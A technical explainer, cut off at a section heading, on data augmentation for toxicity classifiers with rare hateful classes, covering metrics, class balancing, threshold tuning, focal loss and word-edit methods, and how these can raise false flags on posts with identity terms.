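# Data augmentation for toxicity classifiers with rare classes: gains in detection and the risk of new bias

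## Toxicity classifiers, rare classes and the two kinds of error

A toxicity classifier is a model that labels text as toxic (hateful, offensive or abusive) or not, or sorts it into finer classes. Social media platforms, newspapers with comment sections and researchers use these classifiers to screen more text than any staff could read. Most classifiers learn from examples, and hateful examples are scarce, even in collections that researchers put together for this purpose. A classifier trained on few hateful posts tends to miss such posts.

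One response is data augmentation, which adds synthetic training texts to the rare class. People create these texts by altering real posts (swapping words, paraphrasing, or translating into another language and back) or by generating new ones with a language model. They may help the classifier find more hate, but they may also lead it to flag more harmless posts, and some kinds of harmless post much more than others.

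### From labelled posts to a score

Training starts from gold data, meaning real posts that people have labelled, which is slow work. In *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) had three annotators read each of 240,000 tweets and took the majority label. A tweet counted as hateful if it attacked a person or group over a characteristic such as gender or race, as offensive if it contained insults or profanity without such a target, and otherwise as neutral. All three annotators agreed on 93.4% of the tweets, partly because so many were plainly neutral.

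The developer then takes a language model that has already learned general patterns of language, very often Google's BERT, and trains it further on the labelled posts. For each post, the model assigns a probability to every class. The penalty for that post is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct class, and training adjusts the model in small steps to reduce the total penalty. Every post counts equally, so if 4% of the posts are hateful, they supply 4% of the terms in the total, and the model can lower the total most of the way by classifying the other 96% well.

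The trained classifier scores each new text and flags those above a decision threshold that someone has to choose.

### How rare the hateful class is

Zhang, Hangya and Fraser (2024), in *A Study of the Class Imbalance Problem in Abusive Language Detection*, give the class shares for eight English datasets. They measure the skew by the imbalance ratio, the size of the largest class divided by the size of the smallest. Four of the eight:

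| Dataset | Texts | Smallest class | Largest class | Imbalance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta-2018 (Twitter) | 46,452 | hateful, 4% | normal, 72% | 20.3 |
| Davidson-2017 (Twitter) | 24,783 | hate speech, 6% | offensive, 77% | 13.4 |
| Civil Comments, a sample (news comments) | 5,000 | toxic, 8% | non-toxic, 92% | 11.5 |
| Gibert-2018 (a white supremacist forum) | 10,703 | hate, 11% | non-hate, 89% | 7.9 |

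The smallest class in each row is the minority class, which refers to the number of training examples, not to minority groups of people. The rows are only roughly comparable. The 8% in Civil Comments are toxic comments, a wider category than hateful ones. In Davidson-2017 the largest class is offensive language, and only 17% of the text is neither hateful nor offensive, so a model trained on it mostly learns to tell hate from swearing and sees little ordinary conversation. Founta-2018 has shrunk because researchers had to download the tweets again and many had disappeared. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) used 99,996 of its tweets in *HateCheck* and put the hateful share at 5.0%.

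Real traffic contains far less hate than any of these datasets. The HateDay tweets are a random sample from 21 September 2022, and on average 0.7% of them were hateful, ranging from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), a larger audit of the same day, found an average of 0.29% across eight languages. Founta-2018 has the most skewed classes in the table, but its hateful share is still more than ten times that average.

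A dataset can also contain many hateful posts but very few against a particular target group, the group of people that a post attacks or is about. In HateDay, political hate made up as much as 66% of all hate (in the German sample), yet for two-thirds of the languages and countries it was much rarer in the academic datasets than on Twitter. Religious hate tended to be over-represented in those datasets. Across the 12 languages and countries, detection worked better where the targets in the academic datasets resembled the targets on Twitter (a correlation of 0.76), while the amount of labelled data showed no significant relation to performance. Twelve is a small sample, and countries differ in other ways too, but the result is a reason to doubt that a larger hateful class is enough by itself. For example, adding a thousand examples of hate against Muslims may not improve the detection of hate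 against disabled people.

### Two kinds of error and how to count them

A classifier can miss a hateful post or flag a harmless one. Four rates describe how often it does so:

- **Recall** is the share of truly hateful posts that the classifier flags.
- **The false positive rate** is the share of harmless posts that it flags.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged posts that are truly hateful.
- **Hate-class F1** is the harmonic mean of precision and recall for the hateful class. It equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP counts the hateful posts that the classifier flags, FP the harmless posts that it flags, and FN the hateful posts that it misses.

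Accuracy, the share of posts that get the right label, is of little use when hateful posts are rare. If 7% of posts are hateful, a classifier that never flags anything is 93% accurate. Instead, researchers often report **macro-F1**, the plain average of the F1 scores of all classes.

In an invented example, 700 of 10,000 posts are hateful and 9,300 are harmless. Classifier A has a recall of 50% and a false positive rate of 1%. Classifier B, perhaps the same model after some augmentation, has a recall of 70% and a false positive rate of 4%.

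| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts found | 350 | 490 |
| Hateful posts missed | 350 | 210 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 93 | 372 |
| Precision | 79% | 57% |
| Hate-class F1 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

B is slightly better on both F1 scores, and a paper might report this as a small gain. The difference is much larger for the people who write the posts, because B finds 140 more hateful posts but also flags 279 more harmless ones, a fourfold increase in false flags. About two extra false flags for each extra hateful post found may be acceptable if a moderator looks at every flagged post, but much less so if the platform deletes flagged posts automatically.

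The trade also depends on how common hate is. Write π for the share of hateful posts, r for recall and f for the false positive rate. Then

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

Recall and the false positive rate each concern only one class, so in this example they stay the same when the mix of posts changes, but precision changes. If 1% of posts are hateful, A finds 50 hateful posts among 10,000 and flags 99 harmless ones, a precision of about 34%. B finds 70 and flags 396, a precision of about 15%. Compared with A, B now flags about 15 more harmless posts for each additional hateful post it finds. The F1 scores also change order, to 0.40 for A and 0.25 for B. At the Twitter audit's rate of 0.29%, precision would be about 13% for A and 5% for B.

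Augmentation that raises F1 on a test set with 7% hate speech can make a classifier perform worse on a platform with 1%. Most augmentation experiments report F1 on test sets of the first kind, so their gains may not hold on platforms where hate speech is rarer.

Another weakness of macro-F1 is that high scores on the easy classes can offset a low score on a hard one. Zhang and colleagues trained BERT on Davidson-2017 without any remedy for the imbalance and got a macro-F1 of 74.7 out of 100. The F1 was 94.5 for offensive posts, 89.1 for posts that were neither offensive nor hateful, and only 40.5 for hate speech, the class that mattered most.

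### HateCheck

Developers can't learn from these scores what kinds of posts a classifier gets wrong. HateCheck, a test suite by Röttger and colleagues, can reveal some of these errors. It has 3,728 short English test cases in 29 groups, each of which tests one function. Eighteen groups contain different forms of hate, such as threats, slurs, hate phrased as a question, or hate with altered spelling. The other eleven contain harmless text that resembles hate, such as a post that quotes a hateful sentence to condemn it.

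The researchers chose the functions by reviewing earlier work and interviewing 21 employees of 16 British, German and American organisations that deal with online hate. They wrote most of the cases as templates with a gap for the name of a group, which they filled with each of seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. A classifier that treats the groups alike should score the same on each. BERT trained on Davidson-2017 correctly labelled only 35% of the template cases about women, compared with 69% to 74% for every other group. BERT trained on Founta-2018 scored lowest on cases about disabled people, at 37%. The two models share an architecture, so the difference probably comes from their training data.

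*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends the approach to ten languages.

A high score on HateCheck does not mean that a classifier works well on real posts. The cases are short and clear, and its creators warn that a pass shows only the absence of one particular weakness. The share of hateful cases, 69%, is also unusually high. On that mix, the invented classifiers A and B would have a precision of 99% and 97%, so no problem would be apparent. The HateDay study found a large gap between HateCheck and real tweets in average precision, which summarises precision over all possible thresholds. Across the models and languages that Tonneau and colleagues tested, average precision was 87.2% on HateCheck, 40% on academic datasets and 9.4% on the random sample of tweets.

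### Trained classifiers in 2026

Large language models can now moderate posts without task-specific training. A platform writes its policy into the prompt and asks the model whether a post breaks it. This raises the question of whether classifiers that learn from labelled posts are still worth improving.

Some recent news suggests that toxicity classifiers are falling out of use. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets 31 December 2026 as the last day of Perspective API, the Google subsidiary's free toxicity classifier, and mentions lower demand for a standalone tool. At its peak, Perspective API handled 500 million requests a day, according to *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), which found 241 papers that use or study it. Meta is reportedly moving most of its content and advertising review to language models by the end of the year, according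 to MediaPost's *Meta To Use LLMs For Majority Of Content, Ad Review* (2026). Some Meta employees complain that the AI systems miss nuance and take down posts that they should leave up, according to *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026). Meta replied that in its latest tests the newer systems made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and found 10% more violations.

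Measured comparisons are more mixed. In *To Jev or Not?*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026) trained DistilBERT, a small and fast relative of BERT, separately on three hate speech datasets and compared it with systems that had no such training, including the commercial language model GPT-6 Sol. DistilBERT reached a macro-F1 of 0.80 to 0.82 on test posts from the dataset it was trained on. GPT-6 Sol scored lower on two of the three datasets (0.68 and 0.78) and higher on the third (0.90), whose posts annotators had written to fool classifiers. The trained models did badly on datasets they had not been trained on. DistilBERT trained on a set of social media comments fell to 0.27 on HateCheck, where GPT-6 Sol scored 0.98. *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) describes BERT-style models as still dominant in hate speech detection, which fits DistilBERT's results on its own datasets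 but not its results on others.

Part of a classifier's advantage on the dataset it was trained on comes from having learned that dataset's definition of hate. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) describes trained classifiers as strong baselines with a fixed labelling scheme, so a platform may need new labelled posts when its policy changes. A language model can be given the new policy immediately, but it may not apply it well. Paschalides and colleagues found that supplying a dataset's own definition of hate significantly improved agreement with its labels in 8 of 28 comparisons and reduced it in another 8. Those comparisons did not include GPT-6 Sol.

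GPT-6 Sol took about 1.4 seconds per text and cost $1.18 per thousand texts. At that price, screening the roughly 375 million tweets posted on one day in September 2022 would have cost about $440,000. Jev, a commercial model that accepts a written policy but can only answer from a fixed list, came within 1.6 points of GPT-6 Sol on HateCheck at 3% of the cost. For a platform with no labelled posts, a system like Jev seems the sensible place to start, provided someone checks it against a labelled sample.

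*Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline*, a survey by Kath, Badhe and colleagues (2026), describes a division of labour that follows from these costs. Smaller, faster models handle most of the content, while large language models handle ambiguous cases, help human reviewers, and label or write training data for the smaller models. Augmentation is part of that last task, so large language models are a new source of examples for it as well as an alternative to it.

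Language models still make both kinds of error. The survey reports that models tuned on human feedback tend to label too much text as abusive. In the Twitter audit, GPT-5.1 reached high recall only at very low precision, and no threshold gave any of the trained classifiers both high recall and high precision. The trained classifiers did rank tweets well, however, with about half of all hateful tweets in the top 3.2% of scores. Tonneau and colleagues therefore recommend using them to decide which tweets human moderators should read first.

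### Who gets flagged

False flags are unevenly distributed, and identity terms (words that name a group of people, such as "Muslim" or "gay") are a well-documented source of them. Hateful posts usually name the group they attack, so a model can learn to treat the name as a sign of hate. Hartmann and colleagues recount that in Jigsaw's own early evaluations, Perspective scored "I am a gay man" as toxic. On HateCheck, BERT trained on Davidson-2017 correctly classified only 21% of neutral statements about groups (sentences like "I live with two Muslims") and 22% of positive ones. When trained on Founta-2018, it got 59% and 53% right.

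Identity terms are probably not the largest source of false flags in everyday traffic. In the Twitter audit, the largest source was posts that were offensive but not hateful, which made up 38% of the top 0.5% of tweets by hate score. Those posts were at least rude, whereas an identity-linked false positive is a harmless post that a classifier flags because of an identity term. These errors tend to affect people who are talking about their own lives, often members of the groups that moderation is supposed to protect.

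An overall false positive rate can hide a much larger increase for one group. In the invented example, classifier B flagged 279 more of the 9,300 harmless posts than A did. If those flags are spread evenly, the false positive rate rises by three percentage points for every group. But if 465 of the harmless posts, one in twenty, mention Muslims or gay people, and all the added flags fall on those posts, their false positive rate rises by 60 points. Recall, precision and F1 are the same in both cases, so only a separate count for posts with identity terms would show the difference. Many studies report no such count. *Can AI reliably detect online hate?* (Vergani, 2026) summarises a review of 56 studies of hate speech detection, in which only 35.7% fully reported an analysis of fairness or bias.

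Röttger and colleagues proposed augmentation to address the weaknesses that HateCheck exposed, but warned that the added data might introduce other biases. Evaluating any augmentation method therefore means asking whether it detects more of the rare class than changing the share of hateful training examples alone would, and who is affected by the added false flags.

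## What balancing the training set does, and what can be had without new text

Augmentation adds wording that the classifier has not seen and raises the share of hateful examples in the training set. A developer can also raise that share without new text, for instance by copying hateful posts already in the set, so a gain that comes from the higher share alone is not a reason to use augmentation.

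### How the class share changes the scores

Write π for the share of hateful posts in the training set. Let h(x) be the frequency of a text x among hateful posts and n(x) its frequency among harmless ones. By Bayes' rule, the odds that x is hateful are

odds(x) = [π / (1 − π)] × [h(x) / n(x)].

Only the first bracket depends on the class share. If a developer changes the share to π′ and leaves the mix of posts within each class alone, the odds of every text change by the same factor:

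factor = [π′ / (1 − π′)] ÷ [π / (1 − π)].

With 7% hateful posts, the class odds are 7 to 93. Balancing the classes to 50% raises those odds to 1, so the factor is 93/7, or about 13.3. A post that the classifier used to score at 10% had odds of 1 to 9. Multiplied by 13.3, the odds become about 1.48, which is a score of about 60%. Other scores move as follows:

| Score before balancing | 1% | 5% | 7% | 10% | 30% | 50% |
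|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score after balancing | 12% | 41% | 50% | 60% | 85% | 93% |

Balancing changes every score without changing the order of the posts. A threshold of 0.5 after balancing therefore flags exactly the posts that a threshold of 0.07 flagged before.

Guéneau, Celisse and Delange (2026) prove in *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* that, because balancing leaves the order unchanged, it also leaves the best achievable recall unchanged for any limit on the share of flags that are false. They also found that logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, performed almost identically when trained on simulated data with anywhere from 3% to 50% of the examples in the rare class. *Optimizing F-measure* (2012) similarly shows that any score that puts texts in the right order can reach the best possible F1, given the right threshold.

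Balancing also implies a judgement about how many false flags are acceptable. At a threshold of 0.07, the least certain posts that the classifier flags are 7% likely to be hateful, so the developer accepts about 13 false flags to catch one more hateful post. A developer who balances the classes and keeps the default threshold has made that choice, perhaps without noticing.

Synthetic text follows a slightly different formula. Suppose a developer adds k synthetic hateful texts for every real one, and s(x) is the frequency of x among the synthetic texts. The results of Guéneau and colleagues imply that the odds of x then grow by a factor of

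1 + k × s(x) / h(x).

If the synthetic texts have the same mix as the real hateful posts, s(x) equals h(x) and every text gets the same factor, 1 + k, as with copying. Otherwise, the kinds of text that the synthetic examples over-represent get a larger increase than the rest. New text can therefore improve or worsen the ranking of posts, and harmless posts with identity terms may be among those that move up.

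### Where real classifiers depart from the rule

The rule is exact only if the scores are calibrated, so that, for example, 10% of the posts with a score of 10% are hateful, and if copying or deleting is random, so that the mix within each class stays the same. It also requires h(x) and n(x) to be known, whereas a real classifier estimates them from a limited number of posts.

Augmentation can help most under that last condition. A classifier trained on 700 hateful posts has a poor estimate of what hate looks like, and another 700 real posts would improve it even if the class share stayed the same. Copies of the existing posts can't improve that estimate, but synthetic texts might if they add information the originals lack, such as synonyms from a thesaurus or phrasing that a language model has learned elsewhere.

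The class balance of the training set can also lose its effect on a neural network as training continues. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks with errors on one class weighted up to 256 times as heavily as errors on the other, which should work much like copying examples. Early in training, the weighting changed how many test items the networks assigned to each class. The effect then faded, and after enough passes through the data, networks trained with very different weightings split the test items in roughly the same way. This happened with an image classifier for cats and dogs, and with BERT judging whether two sentences meant the same thing.

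This is probably because a large network can eventually get every training example right. It can then keep reducing its loss by making its scores more extreme, without trading errors on one class against errors on the other. For simple linear networks, earlier theory shows that the boundary between the classes settles as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side, so its position depends on where the examples lie and not on how many copies there are. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) work this out formally in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reports later experiments in which the effect fades, as Byrd and Lipton also found.

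Developers usually train BERT for only three or four epochs, while the most heavily weighted BERT models in this experiment needed more than 100 to settle. Copying or weighting examples therefore probably affects a typical toxicity classifier, but there is no reason to expect a factor of exactly 13.3. Deleting examples had a more lasting effect. When Byrd and Lipton removed part of one class, the networks assigned more test images to the other class, and weighting the loss to compensate did not restore the balance. If the boundary ultimately depends on where the examples lie, new text has an advantage over copies, because a reworded post can move a boundary that another copy would leave unchanged.

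Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, found a similar difference between copying and deleting in models built from decision trees, on five tabular datasets. Liu measured calibration error, the average gap between the predicted probability and the observed frequency. Balancing the classes by copying examples raised it from 0.052 to 0.064, while balancing them by deleting examples raised it to 0.186. On the most skewed dataset, deletion left only about 50 training examples, which accounts for most of the increase there. F1 rose with both methods, so F1 alone would not have shown that calibration got worse.

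This matters little to a platform that uses the scores only to decide which posts moderators read first, but much more to one that automatically removes everything above 0.9. Inverting the odds formula can correct the scores after random deletion, but Liu found that it did not work after SMOTE, a method that creates synthetic records by interpolating between real ones. SMOTE changes the mix within the rare class, as does any augmentation that adds new text. Refitting the scores on held-out data cut the calibration error after SMOTE from 0.061 to 0.021.

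### Remedies that need no new text

Take a training set with 700 hateful and 9,300 harmless posts. Random oversampling copies hateful posts until the imbalance ratio falls to a target ρ′, which requires

hateful examples = (size of the largest class) / ρ′.

Full balance (ρ′ = 1) needs 9,300 hateful examples, so each hateful post appears about 13 times and the network may memorise it. *ZeroR@CHiPSAL 2026* (2026), which describes a classifier for Nepali memes, copies hateful memes until the classes are fully balanced and randomly alters the copied images to make memorising harder.

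Random undersampling instead deletes harmless posts until 700 × ρ′ remain. Full balance deletes 8,600 of the 9,300 harmless posts. In *Patronizing and Condescending Language Detection in English and Mandarin* (2026), balancing cut the training set from over 10,000 texts to just over 1,000, so the researchers turned to augmentation.

A developer can also leave the training set alone and move the threshold. The simplest version divides the probability of each class by that class's share of the training set and picks the largest result:

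adjusted score(c) = p(c | x) / share(c).

With two classes, this is the same as setting the threshold at the hateful share, here 0.07. It requires no retraining and maximises balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of harmless posts left alone, but F1 needs a different threshold. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) shows that for calibrated scores the best threshold is half the best achievable F1. If a classifier can reach a hate-class F1 of 0.60, its threshold should be 0.30, and 0.07 would flag far too many posts. It is safer to try many thresholds on labelled posts held out for validation and keep the one that does best on the measure that matters.

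Weighted cross-entropy puts the correction into the training loss. If p is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class c, the penalty for a post is

−α(c) × log p,

where α(c) is the weight of the class. A weight of one over the class size makes each hateful post count 13.3 times as much as a harmless one. Guéneau and colleagues show that this is essentially equivalent to oversampling, but it does not make the training set any larger.

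Focal loss is different, because it weights posts by difficulty:

−(1 − p)^γ × log p.

With γ = 0, this is the ordinary loss. With γ = 2, a post keeps only 1% of its ordinary penalty if the classifier gives the correct class a probability of 90%, and 81% if it gives the correct class a probability of 10%. With γ = 0.2, the adjustment is much milder, and the figures are 63% and 98%. Hateful posts gain weight only to the extent that they are hard to classify, and hard harmless posts gain weight too, so the odds rule does not describe the effect on the scores.

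Zhang and colleagues got their best results with γ between 0.1 and 0.5, usually at 0.2. Higher values lowered performance only slightly on some datasets but considerably on small ones. On 3,000 tweets about the 2020 US election, validation macro-F1 fell from 81.9 at γ = 0.1 to 77.0 at γ = 2. Still, γ = 2 remains common. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), on hate speech in TikTok comments, combines it with class weights. Zhang and colleagues did find somewhat larger values useful with class weights on two-class datasets. In *MUTEX* (2026), a system that marks toxic passages in Urdu, plain class weights did about as well as focal loss with γ = 2 (an F1 of 60.0 against 59.4).

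### Is the gain from augmentation only a badly placed threshold?

In *Is augmentation effective to improve prediction in imbalanced text datasets?*, Assunção, Izbicki and Prates (2023) argue that augmentation is usually unnecessary. Most software assigns a text to the class with the highest score, which means a threshold of 0.5 when there are two classes. When one class is rare, a calibrated classifier rarely scores a text of that class above 0.5, so it misses many of them. Augmentation raises the scores for the rare class, so more texts pass the threshold and recall improves. Researchers then credit the new text, although lowering the original classifier's threshold would have had the same effect.

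They tested this on eight text datasets in which the rare class made up between 4% and 28% of the texts. Three of the datasets concern toxicity. One contains the hateful and offensive tweets from Davidson-2017, and the other two use Civil Comments, with labels for toxicity and for insults. The classifiers were random forests, which combine many decision trees, trained only on word counts from 500 or 2,000 texts. They raised the rare class to 50% by oversampling, SMOTE, simple word edits (synonym replacement, random insertion and random deletion) and several other methods.

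With a threshold of 0.5 for every model, oversampling and the word edits significantly improved balanced accuracy on most datasets. When the researchers tuned the unaugmented model's threshold, nearly all of these gains vanished or turned into losses. Tuning the augmented models as well brought back a gain in only one case. Augmentation also rarely improved the AUC, which does not depend on a threshold. The AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random text from the rare class above a random text from the other class.

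This is convincing evidence about copying, since the theory and the experiment agree, but weaker evidence about new text. A model that uses only word counts ignores word order, so it can't learn much from new phrasing. But it also starts with no information about synonyms, whereas BERT starts with plenty, so synonym replacement may have had a better chance of helping here than it would with BERT. The samples were also tiny. With 500 training texts, the threshold came from 125 validation texts, of which perhaps five to nine were toxic in the three toxicity datasets. The tuned baseline still held up impressively, but modest gains from augmentation would have been hard to detect.

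One result in the supplement fits less well with the rest. With tuned thresholds, some augmented models flagged fewer harmless texts than the baseline did. That could be a real improvement or just a different trade-off with recall, and the averages don't show which. The study also did not cover back-translation or text from language models. Assunção and colleagues accept that new examples drawn independently from the same source as the real ones would help. They argue only against the methods they tried, and whether a better generator can come close to real data still has to be tested.

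### Ten remedies on eight abuse datasets

The most thorough comparison on abusive language is the 2024 study by Zhang and colleagues, whose dataset figures appeared earlier. They trained BERT for ten epochs on each of eight English datasets, five with two classes and three with more, and repeated every run with three random seeds. They tuned settings such as the target ratio or γ on validation posts for every remedy except threshold-moving, for which they used the division formula without tuning.

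| Method | Average macro-F1 | Datasets above baseline |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy (baseline) | 74.02 | |
| Random oversampling | 74.64 | 7 of 8 |
| Focal loss | 74.51 | 7 of 8 |
| Replacement from an abuse lexicon | 74.23 | 6 of 8 |
| Random undersampling | 74.20 | 3 of 8 |
| Weighted cross-entropy | 74.12 | 5 of 8 |
| Weighted focal loss | 74.01 | 5 of 8 |
| Contextual word replacement | 73.92 | 4 of 8 |
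| Threshold-moving | 73.82 | 3 of 8 |
| Over- and undersampling combined | 73.65 | 3 of 8 |

(The counts follow from the scores for each dataset. The paper's own count for weighted cross-entropy is 4.)

Two of these methods write new text: one replaces random words with others that a language model predicts from the context, and the other replaces abusive words with similar ones from a lexicon. Neither beat plain copying on average. The tenth method, borrowing hateful posts from other datasets, was suitable for only six of the eight datasets and beat the baseline on three. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the borrowed posts differed too much from the originals, even though the researchers had matched the class definitions as closely as they could.

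All of these differences are small. Based on the spread between seeds, the gain of 0.62 from oversampling has a standard error of roughly 0.35, so it is suggestive at best, and the gap of 0.13 between oversampling and focal loss is too small to distinguish from noise. The three datasets with 5,000 texts or fewer are especially noisy. On Civil Comments, the standard deviation over three seeds was 0.46 for the baseline but 2.60 for oversampling and 3.04 for borrowed posts. A two-point gain from one run on a dataset of that size is therefore very weak evidence.

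The poor result for threshold-moving doesn't necessarily contradict Assunção and colleagues, because the two studies measured different things. Dividing by the class share is right for balanced accuracy, but Zhang and colleagues scored macro-F1, for which the resulting threshold is usually too low. BERT's scores may also have been badly calibrated after ten epochs. Zhang and colleagues didn't include a baseline with a threshold tuned for macro-F1, so their results can't establish whether oversampling does anything that such a threshold would not.

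Zhang and colleagues also varied the target ratio, and their rule of thumb is to start at half the original imbalance ratio and tune from there. Datasets with more than 10,000 texts tended to do best with a slightly higher ratio, meaning less copying or deleting, and smaller ones with a lower ratio. The rule is approximate. For Founta-2018, with an original ratio of 20.3, the best targets were 10 for oversampling and 15 for undersampling, but for Davidson-2017, with an original ratio of 13.4, the best target was 5 for both. Fully balancing the classes usually gave worse results. On large datasets, heavy copying raised training scores but lowered validation scores, a sign of memorising.

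The odds rule may also explain why halving works. On a two-class dataset, halving doubles the odds, which is like lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.33. Lipton and colleagues' result implies that 0.33 is the best threshold for a calibrated classifier that can reach an F1 of 0.67. On four of the two-class datasets, the F1 for the abusive class on validation posts was mostly between 0.6 and 0.77, so their best thresholds would be around 0.30 to 0.38. Full balance would be like lowering the threshold far below that range.

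For Davidson-2017, Zhang and colleagues also give the F1 score of each class under three of the remedies:

| | Hate speech | Offensive | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 40.5 | 94.5 | 89.1 |
| Contextual word replacement | 41.8 | 94.5 | 89.2 |
| Oversampling | 43.6 | 94.0 | 89.3 |
| Abuse lexicon | 44.1 | 94.5 | 89.6 |

The lexicon improved the hate-speech score by 3.6 points, but copying alone improved it by 3.2, so the new words account for at most about 0.4 points. Undersampling, which only removes text, had the highest macro-F1 on this dataset (76.6, against 76.1 for the lexicon). Class weights can also change the score a lot. On the validation posts, the F1 for hate speech was 23.4 with a small weight on that class and large weights on the others, and 47.5 when the weights strongly favoured hate speech.

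A side experiment by Zhang and colleagues on Civil Comments may overstate the benefit of training on a higher share of toxic examples. With 5,000 comments, the baseline's F1 rose from 76.0 to 79.0 when the imbalance ratio fell from 11.5 to 7.5, about as much as it gained from 20,000 comments at the old ratio. But they resampled the whole dataset. If they then split it as in the main experiment, the test set also contained more toxic comments, which alone raises F1. With 40,000 comments, the remedies for imbalance made little difference. Oversampling scored 79.7, the baseline 79.2 and the abuse lexicon 79.1.

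### What newer comparisons add

*Class-Structure Preservation Beats Diversity* (Inoshita, 2026) is the broadest recent benchmark, though it contains no hate speech. It compares eleven augmentation methods on seven text datasets, using DistilBERT and five seeds. One method, EmbSMOTE, represents texts as points, picks a spot between two texts of the same class, and returns the nearest real training text from that class, so it adds only repeats, much like oversampling. On a dataset of 28 emotions with an imbalance ratio of 528, EmbSMOTE raised macro-F1 from 0.18 to 0.29, while six methods that generated text with an 8-billion-parameter language model reached between 0.20 and 0.26. Inserting random punctuation into existing texts reached 0.28. On nearly balanced datasets, the choice of method made practically no difference.

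These gains are far larger than those of Zhang and colleagues, possibly because the augmented classifiers took about twice as many training steps as the baseline. Every method doubled the size of the training set, and every classifier trained for three epochs. The benchmark does not include a six-epoch baseline, which would have shown how much of the improvement came from extra training. It also lacks plain oversampling and a tuned threshold. Repeats also had a limit, as EmbSMOTE's F1 stayed at zero for six of the rarest emotions. Two of the methods that generate text occasionally scored between 0.07 and 0.33 on such classes, where outside knowledge should be most useful.

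Researchers working with tabular data have had a similar argument. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) reviews 76 papers on SMOTE and related methods. In the papers that introduced them, new methods beat SMOTE in 79% of the comparisons that had a winner. Independent studies found that the gains shrank with strong models and tuned thresholds. Intharah and colleagues also estimate that 37% of applications resample the whole dataset before splitting it into training and test sets. With text, that error would put copies or reworded versions of test posts into the training set and inflate the classifier's test score. Intharah and colleagues want anyone who proposes a new generator to compare it with class weights and a tuned threshold.

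### A fair test of augmentation

Suppose classifier A from the invented example was trained without augmentation and classifier B with it. A has a recall of 50% at a false positive rate of 1%, and B has a recall of 70% at 4%. These numbers don't show whether augmentation helped, because the false positive rates differ. The developer has to lower A's threshold until A also flags 4% of harmless posts, and then compare recall. If A now finds 70% of the hateful posts, augmentation did no more than a lower threshold would have done. If A finds 62%, B's recall is eight points higher at the same false positive rate.

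Some of those eight points may come from repetition rather than the new wording, because real networks don't follow the odds rule exactly and copying can change how they rank posts. The developer therefore needs a third classifier, C, trained on copies of the original hateful posts, with the same class share and number of training steps as B. If C finds 69% of the hateful posts at a false positive rate of 4%, the new wording accounts for one of the eight points.

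The developer has to split the posts into training, validation and test sets before copying or rewriting any of them, and should set the thresholds on the validation posts. Several seeds are necessary because scores vary so much on small datasets. The false positive rate used to compare classifiers should suit the platform. With 0.29% of tweets hateful, as in the Twitter audit, even a false positive rate of 1% gave classifier A a precision of only 13%, so a comparison at 0.1% would be more useful there. That comparison would need a large test set, since 10,000 harmless posts yield only ten false flags at that rate. Two classifiers with the same overall false positive rate can flag very different harmless posts, so the developer should also compare their rates on posts with identity terms.

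## Replacing, inserting and deleting words

The easiest way to get new training text is to change a few words in a hateful post and keep its label. The best-known method, Easy Data Augmentation (EDA), needs little more than a thesaurus and a random number generator. Wei and Zou (2019) tested EDA on five general tasks, such as classifying film reviews as positive or negative, but not on toxicity.

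### One post and its edits

For each new version of a post, EDA picks one of four edits at random. It changes αl words, where l is the number of words in the post and α is the share to change. For deletion, it instead removes each word with probability α. Wei and Zou recommend α = 0.1 for training sets of 5,000 texts or more, or about one change in an 11-word post.

Take the invented post "Immigrants are no better than thieves, and everyone here knows it", which has the label "hateful".

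| Edit | Possible result | Does the label still fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym replacement | Immigrants are no better than stealers, and everyone here knows it | Yes |
| Random insertion of a synonym | Immigrants are no better than thieves, and everyone recognise here knows it | Yes |
| Random swap | Immigrants are no better than thieves, and here everyone knows it | Yes |
| Random swap | Immigrants are here better than thieves, and everyone no knows it | Doubtful |
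| Random deletion | Immigrants are no better than thieves, and everyone knows it | Yes |
| Random deletion | Immigrants are better than thieves, and everyone here knows it | No |

The accusation depends on "no" and "thieves". Synonym replacement skips very common words such as "no", but it can pick a synonym for the wrong sense of a word, such as "better" meaning a person who bets. Deletion can remove any word, and with α = 0.1 it removes "no", "thieves" or both in 1 − 0.9² = 19% of attempts. Training on the last row would then teach the classifier that a compliment to immigrants is hateful. *AEDA* (Karimi, Rossi and Prati, 2021) avoids this loss of information by inserting only punctuation marks, and it beat EDA on all five datasets tested.

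A masked language model can replace words with others that suit the context. Jahan, Oussalah and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Study on NLP Data Augmentation for Hate Speech Detection*, hid 15% of the words in each text, had BERT fill the gaps, and repeated this 50 times for variety. In the invented post, 15% is one or two words. If BERT replaces "thieves" with "criminals", the label still fits, but "us" suits the gap just as well and removes the only abusive word. Replacing "Immigrants" with "Politicians" leaves an insult that most definitions of hate speech don't cover. The basic method picks likely words without using the label, though some variants also give the model the label.

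An abuse lexicon limits the edits to listed words, so a post without one gets no new versions. Replacing "thieves" with "crooks" keeps the label. *LIDA* inserts one to three words from a list of 104 into harmless comments and relabels them as toxic. The list includes "gay" and "lesbian", so a comment about somebody's sister could become a toxic example just because it now contains "lesbian". If the draws are uniform, about 0.6% of the synthetic comments receive one of these two words and nothing else. In the larger of the two training sets, with half as many synthetic comments as harmless ones, that would be about 400 comments.

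### How often the label breaks

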